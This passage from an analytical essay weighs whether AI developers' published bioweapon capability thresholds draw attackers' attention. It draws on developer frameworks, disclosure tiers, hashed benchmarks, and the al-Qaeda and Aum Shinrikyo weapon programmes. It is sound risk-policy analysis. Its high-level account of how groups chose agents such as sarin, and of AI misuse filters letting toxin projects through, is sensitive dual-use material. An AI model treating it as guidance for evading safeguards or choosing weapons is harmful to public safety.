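| **Attackers gain much** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

The redundancy argument shows at most that a threshold belongs in the top row. If everybody already knows about the danger, defenders do too, so naming it neither harms nor helps. Shevlane and Dafoe made the same observation about technologies with a single obvious misuse, where a warning tells people nothing new. To move a threshold from "public domain" to "open source", advocates of naming have to say what defenders gain from it that attackers don't.

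### What defenders lose by silence

When a company publishes a threshold, it makes a promise that outsiders can check. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes its figure from the company's own Risk Report. The lapse lasted 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Readers could see that something had gone wrong because Anthropic had publicly named the danger and said that models at this level needed such filters.

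Published policies also let outsiders compare rival developers. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as having reached its "High" cyber threshold, which led to extra safeguards, a programme of restricted access for trusted users and a public report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under it, though the company may have taken other precautions. An earlier version of the policy had left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses this contrast, which could be drawn only because both policies were public, to argue for a common minimum.

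Governments need warning as well. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that companies disclose, before training a model, how capable they expect it to be and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Official testers could then have staff ready, and governments could prepare their police and cyber defences. Belfield thought that governments caught by surprise might also overreact. Expert forecasts are not accurate enough to replace such notice. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but later tests found that it already had.

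If the redundancy argument is even roughly right, these benefits need not be large to outweigh the added risk. Suppose again that naming raises q from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent, and that better preparation lowers s from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Expected deaths in the original example then fall from 60 a year to 52.5.

The best-known argument for openness about what AI models can do is *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, but was speaking for himself. He argued that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and that reckless policies are harder to defend once the facts are clear. Publishing such evidence might speed up AI development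 by attracting investment. But he thought the people pushing AI development hardest already knew what the models could do, so publication would mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster development.

Christiano was mainly concerned with AI systems taking control from humans. His reasoning about the benefits of publication also applies to weapons, because a company that underestimates its model's knowledge of biology will guard it too lightly against thieves, whatever the thieves intend. His reasoning about the harms does not carry over. In his case the outsiders who learn most from publication are officials and the public, but in biology they also include the novices whom the thresholds are about. He also expected extra enthusiasm for AI to have diminishing effects because developers were already running short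 of computing power and other resources, and would-be attackers don't compete with one another in this way. His ratio therefore doesn't measure how the benefits of naming a weapon compare with the risk.

Since 2025, critics of AI companies' safety reporting have mostly asked for evidence that the companies have the dangers they name under control. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that biosecurity experts and officials must hear immediately if a company finds that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) found that companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that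 a model was safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked three companies' reports against a list of what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related complaint about the risk of losing control of AI systems, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards that rest on opaque judgement. In biology, caution about information hazards is partly to blame for the lack of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons risk breaking security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless substitutes, such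 as growing low-risk bacteria. This and the classification of relevant data leave great uncertainty about the size of the danger.

There is therefore much better evidence that withholding test results and reasoning is a problem than that withholding the names of capabilities is, and the large developers have mostly published the names already. Some of the critics' demands, such as telling biosecurity experts at once, can be met without telling the public anything, but somebody has to run the private disclosure. A member of the US advisory board recalled in *One Study, Two Paths* that during the bird flu dispute there was no good international mechanism for getting the withheld details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

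## The middle position: name the field, withhold the specifics

Most large AI developers have settled between silence and full disclosure. They publicly name the class of weapon they worry about, discuss particular routes to it with people they trust, and keep some information to themselves. This practice makes sense only if a broad name hardly changes which avenue an attacker chooses, and if defenders who need more detail can get it in private.

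### What the thresholds give away

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people with little training or few resources. The OpenAI wording below comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The Google DeepMind wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which recorded it in May 2025.

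| Developer | Who gets the help | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
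| Google DeepMind (May 2025) | An actor with few resources | Carry out dual-use scientific protocols, and so become much more able to cause mass casualties | Not stated |

All three name a class of threat, the second level of the scale of specificity, and none mentions an agent or a method. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other dangers.

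The resemblance goes beyond these three companies. The Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six members and found slight variations on a single threshold: whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people, though some also had thresholds for helping experts. Because information is only part of what an attacker needs, the forum advised companies to treat crossing a threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

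A one-line threshold soon has to be expanded, because testers need specific tasks to test. The forum went on to list five kinds of task that would suggest a model had crossed the threshold: judging ideas for a weapon, acquiring materials, designing the weapon, releasing it, and doing autonomous research. Together they outline a weapons project. The outline is very general, and anyone who has read a history of a state weapons programme could write it, but it reveals more than the threshold itself does.

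Readers learn more from thresholds for expert users. Anthropic has one for new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The top tier in OpenAI's framework covers a model that enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of agents on a US government list, or that can do all the engineering on its own. Neither company names an agent, although OpenAI directs readers to a public classification that does. But Anthropic's wording reveals that the company thinks a shortage of experts is currently stopping such a team. Bostrom warned about this sort of disclosure, in which defenders tell an enemy what they are relying on.

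Anthropic's wording used to be vaguer. In the spring of 2025 the equivalent threshold described substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and gave a few broad examples such as the design of novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) said in its policy notes that it revised the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Google DeepMind (2025) also reported sharpening its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. A more accurate threshold is easier to test and harder for a company to evade, so developers who want good thresholds will keep being drawn towards more specific names, which also reveal more about the threat to readers.

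Naming even broad fields can show how a developer ranks their dangers. OpenAI's framework says that the company mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and that it puts biological tests first because the potential harm is greater. It also says that a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. An attacker still choosing between fields could treat this as advice, though he could find the same conventional ranking in almost any introduction to the subject.

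The wording may change again. OpenAI (2026) described its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, as still the foundation of its approach, and the two upper tiers of the newer document repeat the framework's definitions. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Who may read what

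The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 reporting tiers for biological tests divide the contents of a test report among three audiences. The Forum recommended sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this will create neither an information hazard nor an attention hazard.

| Audience | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the scientific field, broad methods, who took part, sample questions, headline results and limitations |
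| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities |
| The developer and others directly responsible for safeguards | Weaknesses of a particular model, training data and private test questions |

Under these rules, a company could announce that it had tested a model's ability to solve virology problems and publish one of the questions with the virus's name removed. It would tell only trusted contacts which virus it was, who might misuse it and how. If the threat were grave enough, the forum would withhold most of those details from the trusted contacts too. A weakness in a particular model could be disclosed more widely once the developer had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

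The forum thought that even details that look harmless could be hazardous, so it accepted that some companies might withhold the branch of biology they had tested, or describe the participants only in broad terms, if the results made those details revealing. A novice who read that people without laboratory training did surprisingly well in one branch of biology would learn that he might succeed too, and where to start. The forum also wanted training data kept private, partly because of attention hazards, yet it suggested that developers might want to announce that they had left out certain data, such as virology, even though this would reveal which subject worried them.

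Anthropic makes a similar division for new weapons. It publishes the threshold and promises to identify the specific pathways that worry it most and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for detecting and responding to them early.

A network can keep a secret only as well as its members can. If each of 50 recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, and the chances are independent, then

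chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

With five recipients, the figure is about 5 per cent. The forum's advice to tell fewer people as the threat grows therefore makes sense as a way of keeping secrets, but it also leaves fewer people able to prepare for the most serious threats.

### Worrying results, shorter reports

For 8 of its 18 categories of information, the Frontier Model Forum said that the decision to publish should depend on the test results. For example, a company would normally name the model it tested, but the forum thought it should not do so if the test revealed an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may choose to withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little more than an overall level of risk.

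Some of the experts whom the forum consulted argued that companies should be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they report that it has one. If the claim is true, the details give an attacker little to work with, and if it is false, outsiders need the details to find the mistake. Google made such a claim in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quoted Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, as saying that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and reported her view that none had reached it. By these experts' reasoning, Google should publish more about its biological tests than a company whose model has reached that level.

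The results-dependent rule focuses scrutiny on developers' claims that a model is safe. If such a claim is wrong, the developer may release the model without proper safeguards, whereas wrongly declaring a model dangerous mostly inconveniences customers. The rule causes a problem when a developer releases a model that has crossed a threshold. The developer has to claim that its safeguards are good enough, and the public can't judge that claim without knowing roughly what the safeguards guard against.

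Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also often a matter of judgement, as it was for OpenAI with GPT-5. The forum's rule would let a company publish less about models with ambiguous test results, where outside criticism would be most useful. A company could still publish more, but one with commercial reasons to say little could now cite safety as well. A reader who knows the rule may also infer from a report with little detail that the model crossed a threshold.

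AI Lab Watch complains that companies don't say why their test results show a model to be safe. Some of these omissions could be deliberate, because the forum's tiers assigned the detailed interpretation of results to trusted networks. The forum did say that a summary of some of that interpretation might be suitable for the public.

The experts disagreed most visibly about whether to publish the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it tools or training it further on the subject. Many wanted them published because a low score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to raise it. But publication could also help people who want to misuse a model, and the forum did not find enough agreement to include the techniques in the public tier. It suggested that a company instead publish the number of hours it spent or the general approach it took. This seems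 a good compromise, because readers would trust a low score more after 1,000 hours of effort than after ten, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number.

### Hiding the answers but not the questions

When a developer keeps its test questions private, outsiders can't run the test. Bricman (2023) proposed a way around this in *Hashmarks*. Publishing an ordinary test on bioterrorism would be dangerous, because the questions and correct answers together would make a guide to the subject. Bricman's version leaves the questions readable but scrambles the answers.

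The scrambling uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back. The same text always produces the same string, while a text that differs by one letter produces a completely different one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write questions and answers, and hash each answer together with its question. Including the question prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashed guesses and using it on the whole test.
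2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. They answer the ones they can, and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their strings match. He never sees a readable answer.
4. He publishes the questions with the hashed answers. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash what the model replies and count the matches.

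An attacker can still guess answers and hash them. Bricman therefore wanted questions with obscure but unambiguous answers, and a hash function so slow that one core of an ordinary computer could test only about one guess a minute. At that speed, an attacker with a list of 100,000 possible answers would need 69 days to try them all. But with a language model that put the right answer among its first 100 guesses, the attacker would need less than two hours. Bricman saw this problem too, and replied that the aim was to make the search computationally demanding and unattractive, since nobody could make it impossible.

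Hashing the answers addresses the data hazard but not the attention hazard, because anyone can still read the questions and see what the testers fear. Bricman worried that hiding the answers would make matters worse by tempting people to uncover them, including people who only wanted to show off their skill.

As a remedy, Bricman suggested padding a test with many less sensitive questions that would serve as false leads. He took the idea from password theft. Thieves often steal millions of hashed passwords at once and can't put equal effort into cracking them all, especially when few of the accounts are valuable and it is hard to tell which.

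In the earlier example of an attacker with 200 possible avenues, hiding the list of eight among 72 decoys would lengthen his average search from two months to about 16. This padding undoes much of the damage, but he is still better off than he was without a list. Padding also works only if he can't recognise a decoy, so it would do more against a novice than against a trained biologist.

Mixing dangerous questions with harmless ones makes a test less informative. Bricman pointed out that if only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90 per cent and miss every one of them, or score 10 per cent and answer them all. He thought both results extremely unlikely, but less extreme cases can also mislead. Suppose, with the same mix, one model answers 95 per cent of the harmless questions and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, and another answers 85 per cent of the harmless questions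 and all of the dangerous ones. Their overall scores are 87.5 and 86.5 per cent, so the far more dangerous model looks slightly weaker, and a regulator who relied on the scores would focus on the other one.

Bricman also considered scrambling the questions, but a model must be able to read a question to answer it, and it could then translate the question for anyone else. Another idea was to release the test in stages, with correct answers unlocking the next set of questions, but that would concentrate attention on the first set. The scheme also doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score.

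### A threat report that names viruses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how unclear it can be what counts as "specific". It includes five case studies of researchers who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the names of the institutions and countries, as well as "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved". Yet one case study names a virus, another identifies a type of bird flu, and a third gives the group a virus belongs to. The case studies also outline what the researchers wanted to find out or change.

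Anthropic said it withheld details to protect the people in the case studies, who are working scientists. It did not assert that they intended harm, and it feared that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. This reason is unrelated to attention hazards. Naming a virus that many laboratories study doesn't identify anyone, so the report could name viruses and still protect the scientists. Anthropic may also have meant something narrower by "specific agents", since the case studies leave out individual strains, genes and mutations. Either way, the report is poor evidence about whether Anthropic thinks naming a virus is hazardous.

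The names make the case studies more useful. The case studies are about telling worrying projects from routine vaccine research, and a reader who knew only that someone had studied "a pathogen" could not do that. Anthropic described the work as dual-use throughout. It found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity by what it called "adversarial state institutions", most of them ordinary civilian science. To its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before, and Anthropic wanted to start a discussion with governments and the rest of the industry.

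The names probably add little risk, because the viruses are well known and the researchers already had the expertise to choose them. The commentary around the names may add more. Anthropic's analysts explained why particular properties of these viruses would be alarming, which is the sort of expert judgment an amateur can't supply. They also wrote that the company's filters had largely let two projects on toxins proceed, because Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential. This publicly discloses a limit of the safeguard, but it is too general to tell anyone how to get around the filters, and Anthropic needed it to argue that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

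In one of the toxin projects, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in official progress reports. This looks evasive, and Anthropic reasonably drew attention to it. But the same vagueness would look prudent coming from a safety team, and an outsider who sees only the text cannot tell whether a safety team or a weapons researcher wrote it.

### Which kinds of vagueness protect anyone

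Even if attackers learn nothing new from a broad threshold, they may learn from the announcement that a model has reached it that help is now available. Like the research on novice uplift, the announcement could encourage people who had thought such work was beyond them. Withholding the names of agents and techniques would not prevent this, because the encouragement comes from the broad claim that the model can help. In the model, such an announcement could raise both A, the number of people who attempt any attack, and q, the share who choose this avenue.

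Developers address this more with safeguards than with secrecy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before releasing it, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development as well. The Frontier Model Forum warned against drawing undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. If the safeguards hold, an attacker drawn to a model by the announcement won't be able to misuse it, but the announcement may have encouraged them to look for a model with similar abilities and weaker protection.

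Some of the vagueness in the thresholds has no protective value. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that nobody had settled what counts as "significant" help, so each developer has to use its own judgement, which could make companies hard to compare. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks without a model and 15 per cent complete them with one. One company could call this 50 per cent improvement significant, while another could decide it isn't because 85 per cent of the novices still failed.

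The choice of baseline matters just as much. If novices succeeded 10 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, now succeed 20 per cent of the time with publicly available tools, and succeed 25 per cent of the time with a new model, then the model adds 15 percentage points by OpenAI's fixed baseline but only five by a baseline that is updated as public tools improve. If every new model adds five points to the last, a company that uses the updated baseline may never cross its threshold, even as the total keeps rising. The forum recognised this danger but thought a fixed year might prove too rigid in the long run, and it left the question open.

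A company could settle both matters in public without naming any pathogen. It could define significant help as, say, a doubling of novices' success rate on harmless substitute tasks compared with the tools of 2021. An attacker would learn nothing useful from that definition. The present wording disadvantages those who want to hold developers to it. A commentary on Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

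Vagueness about agents and routes does keep useful information from novices, but it also keeps it from defenders outside the trusted networks. Developers largely decide whom to trust, and a health ministry in a small country, a new company that makes synthetic DNA or an academic with no industry connections may never learn what to prepare for. Skilled attackers lose little, since they can work out the routes themselves.

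Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well known the danger already is. Suppose that telling all defenders in the earlier example, with 60 expected deaths a year, would cut each attacker's chance of success from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose also that telling only a trusted network would cut it to 2 per cent and leave the attackers' choices unchanged.

| | Expected deaths a year |
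|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 60 |
| Tell the trusted network | 40 |
| Tell everyone, danger obscure (share of attackers rises from 2% to 6%) | 60 |
| Tell everyone, danger notorious (share rises from 2% to 2.1%) | 21 |

With these invented figures, private sharing is best for an obscure danger and public disclosure is much better for a well-known one. The level of detail matters only through its effect on those numbers. Developers mostly draw their line by detail, which is easier to apply, but obscurity would be a better guide. An agent that has been on government lists for decades may be safer to name than a new route is to describe, even in the broadest terms. The Frontier Model Forum came close to this view when it made an exception to its own tiers, writing that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

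## Do attackers choose weapons because of public warnings?

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, about a kind of weapon the group had neglected. Despite the extreme danger of such weapons, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, kept worrying aloud that such weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get. No other known document supports the fear of attention hazards so directly, so it matters where the sentence came from and what al-Qaeda did next.

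### The al-Qaeda memo

The memo came to light by chance when Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, paid $1,100 for a couple of used computers to replace a smashed laptop (ArtsJournal, 2004). The seller said they came from Atef's office. Cullison quoted the memo in *The Atlantic* in September 2004. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) takes its version from his article and reproduces only an excerpt in English, with gaps.

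It is still unusually good evidence of what Zawahiri thought, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no audience to frighten. The same files contained routine office business. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes a demand that a subordinate explain a $756 mobile phone bill.

Zawahiri was reporting on a book he had nearly finished. He had learned from it that these weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones, that people often notice a germ attack only days later, and that defence is very difficult. It also led him to articles in scientific and medical journals, and he asked Atef to find someone who could get them. This is close to the sequence Bostrom described, in which attention came first and then a search through material that had been in libraries for years. By his own account, Zawahiri became interested because of the claim that the weapons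 were easy to make. A warning that called them terrible but very hard to produce might not have interested him.

The warnings Zawahiri described were also very broad, specific only to the level of a field. Peter Bergen's book on bin Laden, which 911plus excerpts, takes "these weapons" to mean both chemical and biological weapons, and Zawahiri's reading list covered both.

Pita and Gunaratna suggested that the enemy he had in mind might be William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.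 If Tenet was right, discretion by American officials would have made little difference, because an attack on that scale gets wide publicity anyway.

Al-Qaeda's leaders seem to have wanted a weapon of this kind before anyone in Washington directed them to one, which is another reason not to take Zawahiri quite literally. The structure the group formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition of the group's leaders. In the harm model, the warnings are more likely to have raised q, the share of attackers who choose a particular avenue, than the number of attackers.

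### How far al-Qaeda got

Atef and Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999, with a code name meaning "yogurt" and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. They found a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled in Europe for the group but failed to obtain a dangerous strain or vaccines for the people who would handle it. He also complained about the money, and Zawahiri stopped working with him in 2000.

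His successor had a bachelor's degree and had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

Accounts of the programme differ. Tenet wrote in his memoirs, quoted in Scoop's *Excerpt*, that al-Qaeda "spared no effort" to get biological weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the programme's opening budget. In 2005 a US commission concluded that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first estimated. Pita and Gunaratna thought it was characterised by failed attempts to recruit scientists with access to collections of microbes. The programme led to no attack, but the invasion cut it short after about two and a half years, so nobody can be sure how it would have ended.

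The most famous attention hazard in the literature killed no one, as far as anyone knows. The available evidence suggests that it led a very capable terrorist organisation into a small project that went badly, while the organisation was also preparing to kill thousands of people with hijacked aircraft. This is somewhat reassuring about s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it is not evidence against the claim that warnings raise q.

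### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The other standard example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. In the usual telling, Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's biological weapons programme, reasoned that governments would not have outlawed a weapon that didn't work. His programme later killed thousands of prisoners and Chinese civilians.

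The evidence for this story is much weaker than the evidence for the memo. Lewis and colleagues make the claim in one sentence, saying that the ban "informed Japan that Western powers thought biological weapons had utility" and inspired the programme. They don't mention Ishii or quote a Japanese document, and they rely on earlier work by Carus, a specialist in biological weapons. Without a statement from the time comparable to Zawahiri's memo, the claim about Japan's motive is second-hand.

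Even if Ishii did make the argument, he may already have wanted the programme and cited the Protocol to persuade his superiors to give him money, staff and buildings. The same doubt applies to Zawahiri, who was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, but it is stronger for Ishii, a doctor who could easily have thought of using disease as a weapon without the Protocol.

A treaty is also a stronger signal than a safety policy. Governments negotiated the Protocol and accepted limits on what they could do in war, so a reader had grounds to think they took the weapon seriously. The anecdote also leaves out the many other governments that read the same text, most of which did not respond by building a biological arsenal.

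### How Aum Shinrikyo chose

The case of Aum Shinrikyo fits poorly with the idea that attackers choose weapons because of official warnings. The group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and ran what Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, called the most extensive biological weapons programme outside any government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the group's decisions, based on interviews and correspondence with former members, several of them on death row.

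In 1989 the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided to have a troublesome lawyer killed and asked his followers what the most potent poison was. One of them named a bacterial toxin. The killers used other means, but after Asahara's party lost badly in the parliamentary election of February 1990, he ordered his followers to acquire the toxin. In the summer of 1992, according to ICSA, he asked Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, to name an even more toxic bacterium, and told him to get it.

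Asahara therefore got his pointer from inside his own group. Endo had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and other senior members had degrees in physics, chemistry and medicine. A group that can recruit science graduates has members who can rank dangers for it, even if not very well, so it gains less from a government's ranking.

Danzig and colleagues found no apparent strategy in the cult's choice of weapons. Its leaders were attracted to the weapons themselves, and often dropped a project when it became difficult and started another. They were also keen on science fiction, and at one meeting, probably in early 1993, Asahara told them to read more of it and turn its ideas into weapons. They discussed plasma guns and giant orbiting mirrors, and believed the United States had already built many of the weapons they discussed. In this case, at least, they were guided by what they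 thought the enemy had, although those weapons did not exist.

Rivalry within the cult also influenced its choice of weapons. Endo kept lobbying for biological weapons because his standing depended on them, while his rival, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya, was getting results. In November 1993 the cult tried to assassinate the head of a competing religious movement with both nerve gas and toxin. The researchers thought using both made little sense except as a way for Endo to claim part of the credit.

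The cult's choice of nerve gas should trouble a safety team more than any other part of the story. Tsuchiya told the researchers that in June 1993 a superior warned him that enemies might attack the cult with chemicals, and asked him how to identify the agents used. He didn't know where to begin, so he went to a university library and searched for agents an attacker might choose. He reported that sarin would be the most cost-effective. His superior then had him make some, supposedly so that the cult could protect itself. If Tsuchiya was telling the truth, he identified the weapon that later killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway while doing what he thought was a defensive threat assessment. But the cult commissioned the assessment itself, and the material was already in the library.

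The cult's biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone. It produced enormous quantities of liquid, but a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The leaders kept trying despite repeated failures, which suggests that once a group has committed itself, that commitment influences it more than anything outsiders publish.

Asahara had evidently heard American warnings about germ weapons, because he had a theory about why the Americans gave them. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes that after the failures Asahara decided the Americans were exaggerating the threat to lure groups like his into wasting their time. The Japanese edition of the study appears to give the opposite motive, that the Americans meant to discourage would-be terrorists. Bleek's version makes better sense as a reaction to repeated failures, though his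 source is a 2008 interview with one former member. If Bleek is right, a warning can lower q among attackers who distrust the people giving it.

### What a handful of cases can show

None of these attackers left a neutral record. Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague. The head of Aum's biological programme refused to talk to Danzig and colleagues, and those who did talk were describing events 15 or 20 years earlier. The researchers could not record the prison interviews, which lasted an hour at most. They believed many of the prisoners had been honest, but still warned of faulty memories and partial views.

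A bigger problem is selection bias. Writers looking for attention hazards cite Zawahiri's memo because it contains the idea they are looking for. They don't write about a militant who saw Cohen's bag of sugar on television, thought the weapon sounded difficult and went back to explosives. For every group that acted on a warning, hundreds could have heard it and done nothing, without leaving any record.

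A warning can influence few of the groups that hear it and still cause a large proportional increase in the number that try biological weapons. Suppose that 100 violent groups heard the warnings of the late 1990s, that one of them would have tried biological weapons anyway, and that al-Qaeda tried only because of the warnings. The warnings would have influenced only one group in 100, but they would have doubled q from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Defenders would have to halve the attackers' chance of success to offset that increase.

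*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Terrorists had decades to act on these warnings, but no biological attack on that scale followed. This is evidence about the product of q and s, so it could mean that few groups tried, or that several tried and failed unnoticed.

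Training manuals are a better guide to q, since they show what militants thought worth teaching one another. Pita and Gunaratna found that the jihadist manuals available online in 2009 hardly covered biological agents and concentrated on toxic chemicals, along with some useless procedures for toxins. This was more than a decade after Cohen's broadcast and eight years after anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists killed five people and drew heavy news coverage.

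The warnings did persist as rhetoric for years. In February 2009 a Kuwaiti professor, Abdallah al-Nafisi, said on television that a single fighter with four pounds of anthrax could kill 330,000 Americans in an hour. The image closely resembles Cohen's. Such talk might eventually raise q by making a weapon seem glamorous and easy, but it takes no effort, and there is no sign that anyone acted on it.

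### Counting attacks on software

Unlike terrorism, computer security has thousands of public warnings and a way to count the attacks that follow them. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the finder or the manufacturer usually publishes a notice, often with a patch. Security companies can then look for attacks that use the flaw.

The classic study is *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the security company Symantec. They used records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers around the world to check whether malicious files known to exploit particular flaws had been circulating before those flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used that early. The attackers had kept these flaws to themselves for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by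 a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

This evidence supports the worried side less strongly than it first appears to. If q for a biological weapon rose even a hundredfold after a warning, no plausible defence could compensate, but the study measured attacks rather than attackers, and one criminal with an automated tool can attack a million machines in an afternoon. Someone who knows of a secret flaw also has good reason to use it sparingly, because each use risks discovery. Once the flaw is public, he may as well use it on everyone before they install the patch. Some of the increase must therefore come from people who already knew about the flaw.

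The 18 flaws were also unusual because attackers had already chosen to use each of them. Most published flaws attract no known attacks. The security company VulnCheck counted 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first emerged in 2025, and the main public catalogue gained about 48,000 entries that year. That is fewer than two newly attacked flaws for every hundred newly published ones, though the comparison is rough because some of the 884 were years old.

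Attackers had already struck by the day of publication in about 29 per cent of those 884 cases, so disclosure can't have prompted those attacks. It might have prompted attacks on the remaining 630 or so flaws, or 13 for every thousand published. The true number is probably lower, because attacks can go unnoticed for months and some that seem to follow a notice will have started before it.

Attackers who respond to a notice about a software flaw do so quickly. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Anyone who publishes a flaw now has to assume that attackers will read the notice as soon as defenders do.

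A catalogue with 48,000 new entries a year gives attackers little guidance, because they still have to work out which few are worth exploiting. A safety policy that names four or five dangers is much more selective. In this respect, the low rate of attacks on published flaws may understate how much a short list from trusted experts would influence attackers' choices.

In other respects the software figures overstate the effect of attention. A typical notice identifies the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw. The patch reveals more, because a skilled programmer can compare the corrected program with the old one to see exactly what changed. Researchers sometimes publish working attack code as well. An attacker who uses this information has received uplift as well as a pointer, and the counts can't separate the two effects. A capability threshold provides no comparable technical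 help. An announcement that a weakness exists, without saying where, would be a better test of attention alone. Anthropic and OpenAI made one about cryptography in December 2026, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured a response.

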